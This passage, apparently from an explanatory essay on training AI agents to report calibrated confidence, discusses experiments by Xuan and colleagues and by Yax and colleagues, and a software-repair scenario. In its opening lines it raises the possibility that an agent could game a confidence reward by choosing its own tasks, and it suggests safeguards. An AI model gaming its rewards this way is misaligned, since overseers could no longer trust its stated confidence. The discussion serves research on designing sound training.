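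Researchers could avoid this by scoring confidence only on tasks the agent did not choose, and by rewarding its choice of tasks separately, based on how useful each task is or, as MAGELLAN does, on how much the agent is learning from it. Neither experiment shows what happens when an agent can choose its tasks, because Xuan and colleagues set all of their agents' questions and the ALFWorld agent did not choose its tasks either.

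An open-ended goal may never produce a result to train on, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover work with poorly defined success or late feedback. On the software project, training could use the parts of the goal that someone can check, such as whether a repaired test passes for a month or whether the owner reverses a change. But if agents learn what the models in Yax and colleagues' study learned, their confidence about everything else will mostly reflect how settled their answers are. The software agent could be well calibrated on test repairs but confidently wrong every time about whether the payment library records amounts in cents.
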